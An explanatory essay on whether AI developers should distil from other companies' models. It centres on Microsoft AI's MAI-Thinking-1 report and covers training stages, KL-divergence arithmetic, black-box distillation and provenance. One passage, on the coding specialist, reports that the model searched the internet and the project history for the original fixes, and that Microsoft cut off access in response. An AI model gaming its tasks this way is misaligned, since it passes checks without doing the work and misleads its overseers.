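# Learned or Inherited Capabilities: The Case For and Against Distilling from Other Developers' AI Models

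## How language models are trained and what distillation is

A developer can make a more capable AI model by training it on human writing and feedback from tasks, or by training it to imitate the outputs of a stronger model. When the stronger model belongs to another developer, this is called third-party distillation. Microsoft AI grants in *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* that imitation is faster, but holds that capabilities "should be learned, not inherited", because a model trained by imitation stays tied to the stronger model's design choices. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) add the commercial objection that copying erodes the original developer's lead and weakens its incentive to fund more research.

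Both ways start with a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text, called the prefix, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. To write, the model draws a token using these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and repeats. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine the probabilities, to reduce a penalty called the loss.

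### The stages of training

In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict each next token in a huge collection of text. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows, so it is near zero when that probability is close to one and large when it is close to zero. Nobody has to label the text, and every token provides a training signal. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report from Microsoft AI, describes a model pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books, academic papers and news. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a document but has not been trained to respond to requests.

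Mid-training uses the same loss function as the previous stage but changes the training text. Microsoft AI trained its model on another 3.55 trillion tokens in this stage, weighted towards science, mathematics and code, and increased the amount of text the model could process at once from 16,384 tokens to 262,144. Other developers use the stage to add specialist material such as medical databases or a company's internal documents.

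Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also uses this loss, but on example responses to prompts, which the model learns to reproduce token by token. The formula is the same whether a person or another model wrote the responses. One kind of distillation is therefore ordinary SFT on another model's responses.

Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't use example responses. The model writes its own attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes the better attempts more probable. In Microsoft AI's recipe, the score typically comes from running code, from an AI model prompted to act as judge, or from a separate reward model. The recipe samples 128 attempts at each problem, subtracts the group's mean score from each attempt's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 32 of the 128 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, then each right attempt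 gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an attempt gets the same value. Developers also use RL to train models to write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that precedes the final answer.

RL gives a model less information to learn from than SFT, which provides a target for every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post by an AI company, gives the example of a model that wrongly answers "21" to a mathematics question. RL makes the whole attempt less likely without showing whether the model took the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic mistake. However, RL trains the model on text it wrote itself (on-policy), while SFT usually uses text from elsewhere (off-policy), a difference that matters a good deal for distillation.

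SFT does not always come before RL. The Qwen team at Alibaba, whose results Thinking Machines discuss, ran RL on a model that had already gone through SFT. Microsoft AI went straight from mid-training to RL. It trained three specialist models, merged them with SFT, and finished with a short round of RL.

### The forms of distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher. The original version uses the probabilities, which contain more information than ordinary text because a teacher can supply a probability for every possible next token, while text records only the token that came next. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) illustrates the value of this information with an image classifier. The classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage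 truck, but a far smaller chance of being a carrot. Such ratios among the wrong answers contain much of what the classifier has learned about which things resemble each other. Because probabilities this small barely affect the loss, the method divides the raw scores behind them, called logits, by a "temperature" above 1, which flattens the distribution. The same temperature is applied to both teacher and student during training.

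The usual loss for matching probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write q for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's. At each position, summing over every token a in the vocabulary:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(a) × ln( q(a) / p(a) )

The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose only three tokens, "sunny", "cloudy" and "wet", can follow the prefix "The weather today is". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The three terms are 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.2355, 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.0811 and 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.0693. They add up to about 0.085 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

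Now suppose the student sees only the word that the teacher wrote. If that word is "sunny", the SFT loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. For "cloudy" it is 1.204, and for "wet" it is 1.609. The average, weighted by how often the teacher writes each word, is 0.887. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) splits this average into two parts: the teacher's entropy, which is the unpredictability of its own next word (0.802 here), and the KL divergence (0.085). The SFT loss is higher than the KL divergence because it includes the entropy, so the higher number doesn't mean the student is doing worse. Training the student can't change the teacher's entropy, so on average both losses train the student to match the teacher's probabilities.

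Training on sampled text is noisier than training on the teacher's probabilities. Hinton and colleagues derived a formula for how training pushes each token's logit. At a temperature of 1, the push equals the token's target probability minus the student's probability for it. Matching the teacher's probabilities pushes "sunny" up by 0.2 and the other two words down by 0.1 each. A single sampled "sunny" pushes that word up by 0.5. One time in ten the teacher writes "wet", which pushes "sunny" down by 0.5 and "wet" up by 0.8. Over many samples, these pushes average out to the ones from matching probabilities, so the student can in principle learn the same things from text, but it needs more of it.

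Early evidence suggested that a student could learn well from whole responses, even though seeing only one or a few of an astronomical number of possible responses should make this problem worse. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, trained a translation model, had it translate the training sentences, and trained a smaller student on the translations. For each sentence, they kept only the best translation that a search procedure could find. In their German–English work, the single translation that a minimal search returned held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability. The student nonetheless did better on English to German than one trained to match the teacher's probabilities word by word, and about as well on Thai to English.

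Both methods can leave the student training on text it did not write. In use, the student continues from its own text, including its mistakes, and may reach prefixes that never appeared in the teacher's text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. In Thinking Machines' version, the reward for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's. In the weather example, a student that writes "sunny" gets ln(0.7/0.5), or +0.336, and one that writes "wet" gets −0.693. The student gets feedback as often as in SFT, but on its own text.

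The average of that reward over the student's choices is −0.092. This is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, which is the KL divergence with the two models swapped. The swap matters when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. Song and Zheng illustrate this with a teacher distribution that has two separate peaks and a student that can form only one. Ordinary, or "forward", KL makes the student spread across both peaks and put more of its weight in the gap between them, while reverse KL makes it concentrate on one peak and miss the other.

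A teacher's token scores measure agreement with the teacher, which can differ from correctness. In an example from Thinking Machines, a small model treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic, when the correct answer is zero because the ice melts. The larger teacher penalizes the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is likely given the text before it.

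In self-distillation, the teacher is an earlier or specialised version of the same model, so the method does not require another developer's model. Microsoft AI collected attempts that its models had written during RL, kept the successful ones, used them for SFT on a mid-trained model, and then resumed RL from that model. About a million reasoning traces were enough to match the teacher's performance. In another variant, developers show one copy of the model a worked solution that it will not have in ordinary use, and train a second copy, without the solution, towards the first copy's predictions. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which discusses models that operate websites, points out that self-distillation requires the model to have the relevant competence already, and that a model with 4 billion parameters typically lacks it on realistic web tasks.

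### What a text-only teacher allows

A developer can use any of these methods if the teacher is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run subject to its licence. Thinking Machines used open-weight Qwen3 models as both teacher and student. Conventional probability matching requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens, though *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) mentions recent methods that avoid this requirement.

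Many of the strongest commercial models are available only through a paid interface, or API, which takes a prompt and returns text. SFT on the teacher's text works there without modification, but matching the teacher's probabilities is at best partly possible because the API returns few or none of them. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returned the log-probability of each token the model wrote, along with those of up to five likely alternatives. RubyDoc.info's *Class*, a reference page for one of OpenAI's programming libraries, gives the maximum as 20. A full set of probabilities would cover every token in the vocabulary, and the OpenAI vocabulary that Microsoft AI adopted for its own model has 200,019.

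On-policy distillation in its usual form requires the teacher to score text that the student wrote, but OpenAI's option covers only the tokens that the OpenAI model itself generates. Microsoft AI met the same obstacle when it wanted to compare base models by the probability they gave to a fixed set of documents. Most interfaces do not allow that calculation, so the company compared only open-weight models and its own.

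Researchers have built substitutes that need only text. According to *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), such a method has to recover guidance from the teacher's written answers and apply it to answers the current student has just produced. In generative adversarial distillation, a second model learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and its output serves as the student's reward. Another method compares the two models' answers to a prompt, turns the differences into grading criteria, and rewards the student for meeting them. These methods keep the student working on its own text, but they give one score per response, which makes them more like RL than the white-box version, which has full access to the teacher and gives one score per token. They also make training more complex, so *SODA* (2026) proposes a replacement for the adversarial method that needs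 less computation.

Even the text a developer gets from a closed model may be incomplete. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, its interface never returns the raw reasoning trace. Customers get the final answer with either a summary of the reasoning or, by default on many models, an empty field. So distilling from a closed competitor will mostly mean SFT on its text, and experiments that trained the student on the teacher's full probabilities are only indirect evidence about how well that works.

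### From compression to imitation

Distillation began as a way for developers to shrink their own models. Hinton and colleagues at Google credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with having already compressed a group of models into one, and called their own more general method "distillation". They wanted to replace models too cumbersome to serve to large numbers of users. In one experiment they trained a single speech-recognition model on the averaged predictions of ten, and it kept more than 80% of the accuracy gained by averaging. Kim and Rush also trained their own teacher, the model whose outputs the new model learns from. The teacher can also be another developer's model, as it was for two models that academic groups published in March 2023. Both were built on LLaMA, a family of base models recently released by Meta. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's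 text-davinci-003 expand 175 human-written examples into 52,000 instructions with responses, then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them, all for under $600. In a blind comparison judged by five of the researchers, Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model 89. They restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms of use prohibited developing models that compete with OpenAI. Later that month, LMSYS made *Vicuna* (2023) by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted to a sharing website. Using GPT-4 as the judge, the team estimated that Vicuna reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but called the test "fun and non-scientific".

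## Microsoft's claim and the model built to support it

Microsoft AI, the division that develops Microsoft's own models, argued against imitation twice in June 2026, for slightly different reasons. In the announcement of its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, it objected that inherited intelligence lacks the steerability that real-world use requires, because a model trained that way remains "fundamentally tied to the design choices of its teacher" and copes badly with unfamiliar circumstances. Steerability is how readily a developer or user can change what a model does. In the model's technical report, Microsoft AI objected that imitated intelligence lacks "the steerability and robustness essential to long, enduring climbs", using "climb" to mean a long RL training run.

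Neither passage comes with an experiment or a citation, and each is only a sentence or two long. Between them they contain four premises:

1. Imitation transfers less than it seems to. The student reproduces the teacher's answers on familiar tasks without acquiring the competence behind them.
2. The student stays tied to its teacher. It takes on the teacher's design choices, and its own developer then has trouble changing them.
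3. The student fails in new situations, meaning tasks unlike those that the teacher's outputs covered.
4. The student stops improving under RL sooner than a model that never imitated a teacher.

Microsoft AI comes close to stating premises 2 and 3 in the announcement. Premise 4 is an interpretation of the remark about long climbs. Premise 1 is only implicit. The company writes that doing without a third-party teacher meant "forcing our model to truly learn the tasks at hand", which makes sense only if an imitator does not truly learn them. It is also unclear what "robustness" means in the technical report. It could mean that the model copes with unfamiliar tasks, or that training does not collapse partway through a long run, as it did several times for Microsoft AI.

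Some of the premises can be true while others are false. A student might pick up its teacher's tone and habits of refusal but miss much of its skill, in which case premises 1 and 2 would both be true. If the student copied its teacher perfectly, premise 1 would be false and premise 2 would hold even more strongly. Premise 4 probably matters most to a developer deciding what to do. If RL works as well on a distilled model as on any other, the developer can use distillation for a quick start and repair the gaps in skill afterwards. If it doesn't, distillation limits the model's later skill in a way that no amount of further training can fix.

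All four also depend on a difference between imitating a model and imitating people. Pre-training itself imitates human authors, with the same loss that a developer would use on text from a teacher model. Microsoft AI says it wants pre-training to produce a model with capabilities "learned from human knowledge, rather than imitations of existing AI models". Since this still involves imitating people, the objection must be that text from another model is a worse thing to imitate, or that imitation is the wrong way to acquire skills, such as step-by-step reasoning, that RL can teach directly.

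### Pre-training without a teacher

MAI-Thinking-1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters to process each token. In half of its 78 layers, a component called a router selects 8 of 512 blocks of parameters, the "experts", for each token. The model has 962 billion parameters and uses 34.7 billion of them per token, which Microsoft AI rounds to 1 trillion and 35 billion. The number of parameters used per token largely determines how much computation each token takes.

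Pre-training used 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips. Of the 30 trillion tokens, 54.6% were computer code, 15.8% science and engineering text, 14.9% general web text and 5.4% mathematics. Only about 300 billion tokens of high-quality mathematics were available, so the model trained on them more than five times on average. It trained on only about half of the available web text.

To keep other models' outputs out, Microsoft AI used no text written by language models at this stage and no open-source training datasets. It also excluded huggingface.co, a site where developers share models and datasets, and filtered its sources for AI-generated content. The company writes that it "make[s] an effort" to remove such content, but some probably got through, because the corpus includes web pages up to September 2025 and PDFs up to December 2025, years after chatbots came into wide use. Mid-training drew on the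 same corpus, with 55% code and 35% science and mathematics, and added no reasoning traces. Microsoft AI did use other developers' models as tools, including an Alibaba model that helped find near-duplicate documents.

The company then compared its base model with open-weight ones on text that none of them should have seen. It measured bits per byte, which is the sum of the negative base-2 logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to each token of a document, divided by the document's length in bytes. Lower is better, and scores can be compared between models that split text into tokens differently. On unpublished science and engineering problems, Microsoft's base model scored 0.398, behind the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro at 0.394 but ahead of Kimi-K2 at 0.404 and DeepSeek V3.2 at 0.415. The four models ranked in the same order on code, mathematics and question answering.

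This comparison somewhat favours Microsoft, because it had chosen its mixture of training text to do well on a wider set of tests that included these, and the code test consisted of Microsoft's internal software. But its lead over models of similar active size is consistent. MAI-Thinking-1 therefore began RL from a strong base, whatever it gained or lost by having no teacher.

### Learning to reason from scratch

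Microsoft AI started RL from a model with no prior exposure to reasoning traces. Developers can instead fine-tune on example traces first, so that the model already reasons at length when RL starts. Microsoft AI used a short prompt to instruct its model to think before answering, and the model had to learn by trial and error which ways of thinking led to right answers.

Because the recipe scores each attempt against its group's average, the model learns nothing from a problem when all 128 attempts fail or all succeed. Microsoft AI therefore tried each problem 16 times first, dropped it if fewer than 5% or more than 80% of attempts succeeded, and otherwise generated the full 128. It trained only on problems with a final success rate between 10% and 80%. On the hardest of these, with a 10% success rate, a right attempt gets a value of +3.0 and a wrong one −0.33. On the easiest, with an 80%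 success rate, the values are +0.5 and −2.0 (leaving aside small adjustments for language and length). An attempt with the rarer outcome therefore has a stronger effect on training.

Microsoft AI initially capped attempts at about 8,000 tokens, then doubled the cap repeatedly until it reached 128,000. Starting with a low cap saved computation while the model could not yet make use of long reasoning.

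Microsoft AI says the central technical problem was keeping such a run going for thousands of steps. The model can settle on a few habits and stop trying anything else, or its choices can become more and more random. Researchers track both problems by measuring the entropy of the model's next token. Microsoft AI set a target for entropy and steered towards it by adjusting a limit on how far one round of training could raise a token's probability. The limit started at 2.5 times the old probability. When entropy fell below the target, the limit rose in small steps, to 5 times at most, so that the probability of unusual choices could increase faster. When entropy was too high, the limit came back down.

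As the model's reasoning traces grew longer, it began mixing foreign words into them. This coincided with numerical problems that destabilised training. Microsoft AI responded by adding a small reward for keeping to English. It also penalised length, more heavily on easy problems than on hard ones, to discourage pointless repetition. When a run collapsed, the company used self-distillation to transfer the run's progress to a fresh model.

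### Three specialists and a merger

Microsoft AI ran three climbs from the mid-trained model, each with its own tasks and rewards.

The science and mathematics specialist had over 5 million problems, drawn from textbooks, academic papers, forums, competition archives and paid suppliers. Some 550,000 formed the most challenging part. More than half were mathematics. Each problem had a reference answer that software or an AI judge could compare with the model's answer. A separate set of 160,000 programming problems came with test cases.

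The company turned real software projects into exercises for the coding specialist. It started with 102 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, on the public site GitHub. About 4.87 million met three conditions: developers had accepted the change, it was linked to a reported issue, and it included both new code and new tests. An AI agent then tried to rebuild each project as it stood before the change, in an isolated environment where the model could edit files and run commands. The model had to resolve the issue, and it earned credit if tests that had failed before now passed and no other tests broke. After all the checks, 265,617 exercises remained, or 5.5% of the 4.87 million. Microsoft AI found the model looking for the original solution on the internet and in the project's stored history, so it restricted network access and deleted every later change from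 that history. The specialist also practised using other tools, such as booking and inventory systems, on more than 130,000 synthetic tasks.

The third specialist learned helpfulness and safety, where right answers are harder to define. Its rewards came from a model that predicted human raters' preferences, from AI judges and from automatic checks on things like response length. A simple average of these scores would have given some unsafe answers high rewards. In one audit, 87.8% of the responses that broke Microsoft's safety policy still got at least 3 out of 5 from the preference model. So the company gave any response that broke the policy the minimum reward, however good it was otherwise.

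Microsoft AI then merged the three specialists by SFT on their successful responses. Science and coding supplied 56% of the examples but 89% of the tokens, because their reasoning traces are long. Helpfulness and safety supplied a third of the examples and only 2% of the tokens, and the company reports that this imbalance did no harm. A short final round of RL improved safety and style and cut unnecessary refusals. That round had to include some science and coding problems, since without them the model slowly got worse at complex reasoning.

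### How good the result is

MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, and 94.5% on the 2026 edition. It scored 87.7% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems.

Microsoft's model scored 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can fix or extend real software projects. This was almost level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 53.4%, but well behind the open-weight Kimi K2.6, at 58.6%. It did worse on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, scoring 46.0% against 59.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model than Opus 4.6. Microsoft AI used the scores that the other models' developers had published, so the test conditions may have differed slightly.

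The company also had professional raters compare its model's answers with Claude's on 1,276 tasks without knowing which model wrote which. MAI-Thinking-1 won 49% of the comparisons with Sonnet 4.6 and lost 45%. Microsoft AI describes this as a preference for its model. But if each task produced one independent verdict, chance could shift the difference by about five percentage points either way, so a four-point lead is compatible with a tie. The model won 43% of the comparisons with Opus 4.6 and lost 52%, a gap too large to attribute to chance under the same assumption.

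Overall, MAI-Thinking-1 was roughly on a par with Sonnet 4.6 in ordinary use, close to Opus 4.6 at repairing software and clearly behind at the command line. That is a good result for what Microsoft AI calls its first in-house reasoning model. It shows that a developer can become competitive without copying a stronger model if it has thousands of the best chips and the staff to build a quarter of a million software exercises. Even if everything in the technical report is correct, a small company or a university could still have no practical alternative to distilling from a stronger model.

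### The missing comparison

The four premises compare a model distilled from another developer's model with one trained without such distillation, and Microsoft built only the second. To test the premises, it could have fine-tuned a copy of its mid-trained model on reasoning traces from another developer's model, such as an open-weight one, and then put that copy and an unmodified copy through the same RL. If premise 4 is right, the distilled copy should start ahead and level off sooner. Testing both copies on unfamiliar tasks would give evidence about premise 3, and trying to train away a habit learned from the other developer's model would give evidence about premise 2.

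Microsoft AI describes no such experiment in its accounts of pre-training, the three climbs and the merger. This is a little surprising, because another design principle in the same report is that "every decision must be testable", and the company applied it to many smaller decisions. It compared arrangements of experts, mixtures of training text, and ways of choosing traces for self-distillation.

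One of those comparisons shows why the missing one matters. Microsoft AI trained two earlier models, each with 23 billion active parameters, on about 20 trillion tokens. They differed only in their training mixture, which was heavy in science text for one and heavy in code for the other. As small-scale trials had suggested, the science-heavy model was better at first on a test of science text. Midway through training, the code-heavy model overtook it on that test and stayed ahead. The company suspects the cause was repetitive content in two science sources, which helped small models but left a large one with little more to learn. Under Premise 4, distillation would follow much the same pattern, a fast start and then a stall, and this example makes that more believable. It also shows that a sensible expectation about training can easily be wrong, which is a reason to run the missing comparison.

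Comparisons with rival models can't show whether distillation works better than training without it. Kimi K2.6 beat MAI-Thinking-1 by 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, and Sonnet 4.6 beat it by 13.1 on Terminal-Bench. Even if both rivals had learned from other developers' models, distillation might not explain their leads, because they also differ from Microsoft's model in data, computing budget and much else. For the same reason, a win by Microsoft's model over a distilled one would not show that distillation was worse.

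The benchmarks are also a poor guide to new situations. Two of the specialists were trained on competition mathematics and software repair, so high scores there show that the training worked on the kind of task it targeted. The learning curves are more informative. Microsoft AI reports that performance kept rising over thousands of RL steps, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling brought a similar gain. Evidently, a model with no outside teacher can keep improving for a long time. The part of premise 4 that remains open is whether a model with such a teacher would have stopped improving.

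### Microsoft's interest in independence

Microsoft has commercial reasons to prefer its own models, whatever the merits of distillation. It owns a stake in OpenAI that may be worth more than $100 billion, sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and uses them in products such as Copilot. According to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's coverage, relations between the two companies have worsened over the past year or so, and Microsoft has increasingly tried to reduce its dependence. Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026) treats the launch of MAI-Thinking-1 as a hedge against that dependence. DeepLearning.AI's *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* describes it as the first reasoning model Microsoft has built without distilling or fine-tuning another developer's model.

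The announcement is consistent with this. Alongside the principle about learned capabilities, Microsoft AI lists "self-sufficiency across the entire stack", from its own chips to its own training software, and it repeatedly presents the model's "clean, traceable and enterprise-grade" data as a reason for businesses to buy. A company that distilled from OpenAI would still need OpenAI for its next teacher model, and would find it harder to tell customers exactly what had gone into its own model.

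The provenance argument does not depend on any of the four premises. Microsoft AI writes that if it cannot account for what shaped a model, it cannot fully understand the model's behaviour or credibly improve it. That could be true even if distilled models were just as capable, adaptable and trainable as others. Customers who want a documented history for legal or regulatory reasons would also prefer a model that was not distilled from another developer's. The premises may still be true, but Microsoft would probably have taken the same route without believing them, so its choice is weak evidence that it has good private grounds for doing so.

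### Later models

Microsoft has applied the policy to at least one other model. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) describes a small coding model, also from June 2026, as trained from the ground up "without distillation from third-party models". The MAI-Thinking-1 announcement still included "We don't distill from other labs" when the company updated it on 12 August.

Microsoft changed the recipe somewhat for later models. The successor to that coding model uses MAI-Thinking-1's training corpus plus other material, including "cold-start" data, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash Data Card*. In this field the term usually means example responses that a model learns from before RL begins, a step Microsoft omitted for MAI-Thinking-1. The entry gives no source for the examples. If Microsoft's own models or employees wrote them, Microsoft has kept to its policy. Microsoft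 AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Data Card*, which covers a security model, describes synthetic programming tasks "at scale" as well as synthetic security tasks, so the ban on model-written material in MAI-Thinking-1's pre-training does not extend to the later stages of these models. Synthetic tasks need not involve a third-party teacher either.

In October 2026 Microsoft finished pre-training a much larger base model, MAI-Base-2, with 2.8 trillion total parameters and 80 billion active. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told employees that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and had needed a quarter of the computing power to train, 凤凰网 reports. He based the comparison on technical information that Microsoft holds about OpenAI's models. Such a lead would weaken the case for distillation, which has less to offer a developer whose base model is already ahead of the available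 teachers.

Microsoft released seven more models the following month, and it markets them mainly on price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that the new MAI Code 2 has 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. A developer could reach figures like these with or without a teacher, so they don't show whether Microsoft kept to its rule.

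## Which uses of another model count as inheritance

Microsoft had a rule against third-party distillation, but other models still contributed to the training of MAI-Thinking-1. Alibaba's Qwen3 models helped choose its training text, language models wrote and graded many of its exercises, and some chatbot prose probably remained in its web pages. Few people would call any of this distillation, but each use passes on something from another model. Whether a model's capabilities are learned or inherited is a matter of degree, and it depends on what other models did during its training.

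One way to decide whether a use counts as inheritance is to imagine replacing the other model with an equally competent one from a different developer. If the swap would noticeably change the student's manner, habits of reasoning or views, the student inherits from the original model. Otherwise, the original model was only a tool. The table applies this test to the main roles, starting with those that pass on the most behaviour.

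| What the other model does | What reaches the student | In MAI-Thinking-1's training |
|---|---|---|
| Writes reasoning traces | Its methods, habits and conclusions, token by token | Only from Microsoft's own specialists |
| Writes answers | Its conclusions and manner, without the route to them | Only from Microsoft's own specialists |
| Appears unlabelled in web text | The same as for answers, diluted and from many models at once | Probably some, despite filtering |
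| Grades attempts by its own judgement | Its preferences, in the student's own words | Yes, by unnamed models |
| Writes tasks | Its idea of what is worth practising | Yes, by unnamed models |
| Filters data | Its preferences among texts that already exist | Yes, by Qwen3 and unnamed models |
| Checks attempts against a known answer | Little except its mistakes | Yes, by unnamed models |

The order of the rows is a judgement, and quantity can change it. A handful of copied answers would matter less than using another model to grade millions of attempts. The table covers only students that start from their developer's own parameters. Starting from another developer's base model would rank above every row, because the student then begins with everything that model has learned.

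### Copying and grading

A student trained on another model's text copies the unwanted parts too. In the earlier weather example, the teacher's entropy was 0.802 nats per word, or 1.16 bits. At that rate, a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens would carry about 11,600 bits about the teacher's choices. Many of those choices are trivial, such as picking one synonym over another. Others determine which approach to try first, how often to check a result and when to give up. A student trained only on answers has to work out its own way to reach them. Anthropic withholds Claude's raw traces, so a developer copying from Claude gets mostly answers.

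A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information per attempt, and the student model wrote the attempt itself. The source of the grade matters more than the amount of information in it. When Microsoft's judge models checked science and mathematics answers against a reference, any two competent judges would nearly always have agreed, so the information came almost entirely from the answer key rather than the judge.

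Grading style is different because there is no answer key. Microsoft AI wrote a style guide that calls for few emojis and no flattering introductions, among other things. It then had language models score answers 0 for major problems, 1 for minor problems and 2 for none. This scale worked better than finer ones, and the company's explanation is that it gave the judge more freedom to interpret the guide. That freedom also lets a judge's own preferences affect the scores.

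Microsoft found that grading by AI models tended to make responses longer and more heavily styled, and it counteracted this with automatic checks and a reward model trained only on human preferences. A grader can therefore pass on a habit even if the student never trains on text the grader wrote, so it matters which model does the grading. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader.

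Grading also becomes more like copying as it gets more detailed, and in on-policy distillation the teacher scores every token. Microsoft's training for honesty falls between grading and copying. A model with access to search wrote a reference answer to each factual question, and a judge rewarded the student for agreeing with that answer. The student could pick up the other model's factual claims, including any errors, but it was not rewarded for matching the wording.

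Microsoft AI built the reward model it used in RL from its own base model, but it does not name the other RL judges, which could have been Microsoft's, OpenAI's or Alibaba's. It does name the judges that scored the finished model on public tests, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tracing inheritance requires the names of the RL judges, because a judge that only scores the finished model passes nothing to it.

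### Writing the exercises

Language models also wrote many of the tasks. In Microsoft's pipeline, models started from a plain-English description of a system, such as one for booking travel, and wrote the tools, filled a database, and invented customer requests. Models also wrote new software problems and rewrote vague descriptions of existing ones. Microsoft AI does not name these models either.

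When another model writes the tasks for RL, it influences the student by choosing which requests customers make and which difficulties come up. A poor selection would leave gaps in the student's skills. The student doesn't learn to reproduce the text of the tasks, because training adjusts only the probabilities of tokens that the student wrote. It inherits more if the other model also decides what counts as success, as when that model writes both a request and the criteria for grading the result. A software exercise built from a real project is safer in this respect, because its tests come from the project's developers.

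Prompts can also contain text from other models. Microsoft took prompts from conversations with its Copilot assistant, which has used OpenAI's models, and from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. If those conversations included earlier chatbot replies, the student had to continue from them. That could influence its tone, though much less directly than SFT on the same replies would.

In one step, Microsoft used models to remove tasks but not to write them. To rate the difficulty of each science and mathematics problem, Microsoft had four tiers of models attempt it. When the strongest tier usually failed, a judge compared that tier's most common answer with the official one, without knowing which was which. If the judge preferred the model's answer, Microsoft dropped the problem rather than replacing the official answer with the model's.

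### Why deleting differs from writing

Microsoft AI relied on the same distinction in pre-training. When it used a language model to extract text from web pages, the model could only keep or remove parts of the original. For science pages, it split each document into sections, with equations and code blocks as separate units, and had the model keep or remove each one.

A little arithmetic shows how much this restricts the model. Let p(x) be document x's share of the original collection, and let Z be the fraction of the collection that the filter keeps. After filtering, the new share p′(x) is:

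p′(x) = p(x) / Z if the filter keeps x, and 0 if it does not

Microsoft's quality filter for general web pages discarded the bottom 70% of English documents, so Z, the fraction kept, was 0.3, and each surviving document's share rose by a factor of 3.3. The survivors' shares stayed in the same proportions. Any document with a share of zero stayed at zero, so the filter couldn't add a sentence that nobody had posted. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats per document, regardless of document length. This limit doesn't apply to a model that writes, because it can produce text that was never in the collection.

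How much a filter can shape a text depends on the size of the pieces it removes. A filter that could delete single letters from a long enough page could spell out almost anything, so filtering only whole sections or documents is a safeguard. The source material also matters, because a set of chatbot answers still consists of chatbot answers after filtering.

Within those limits, Alibaba's models had a fair amount of influence. One of them, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, turned every web page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content of a text. Microsoft used the embeddings to look for near-duplicates and to score pages for qualities such as factual accuracy and educational value. The filter that discarded the 70% used those scores. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, rated the quality of web pages about code. Microsoft tuned its instructions with about 2,000 human labels so that its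 ratings would match people's judgements. The resulting dataset had about 233 billion tokens, equal to less than 1% of the unique text available for pre-training.

Kili Technology, which sells data labelling, objects in its *Data Story* that a competitor's tools helped decide which data counted as clean. It accepts that this doesn't contradict the claim about distillation. That seems right. Another good embedding model would have kept somewhat different pages, but it is hard to see how filtering pages this way would make the student sound like Qwen.

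The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is a more literal case of adopting a competitor's design choices. Microsoft AI had seen somewhat better results from tokenizers it trained itself, but chose OpenAI's o200k_base because it fitted the company's existing tools. Changing MAI-Thinking-1's vocabulary now would require substantial retraining. But the vocabulary is a list of text fragments and contains no answers, opinions or ways of responding. If being tied to another developer's design choices made a model an imitator, MAI-Thinking-1 would be one, so the objection must be about behaviour.

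### Chatbot text on the web

AI-written web pages are a hard case because the developer training on them didn't choose a model to learn from. In pre-training, a model learns from a chatbot's article just as it would if someone had collected that article for distillation. But the article is one among billions of documents, most of them written by people and the rest by many different models, so one model's habits need not dominate.

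The total amount of chatbot text could still be large. MAI-Thinking-1 trained on 4.5 trillion tokens of general web text. If, for illustration, one token in a thousand came from a chatbot, that would be 4.5 billion tokens, far more than in Alpaca's 52,000 short examples. The comparison overstates the effect, because Alpaca's examples came last in training with nothing else mixed in, while these would be scattered through 30 trillion other tokens.

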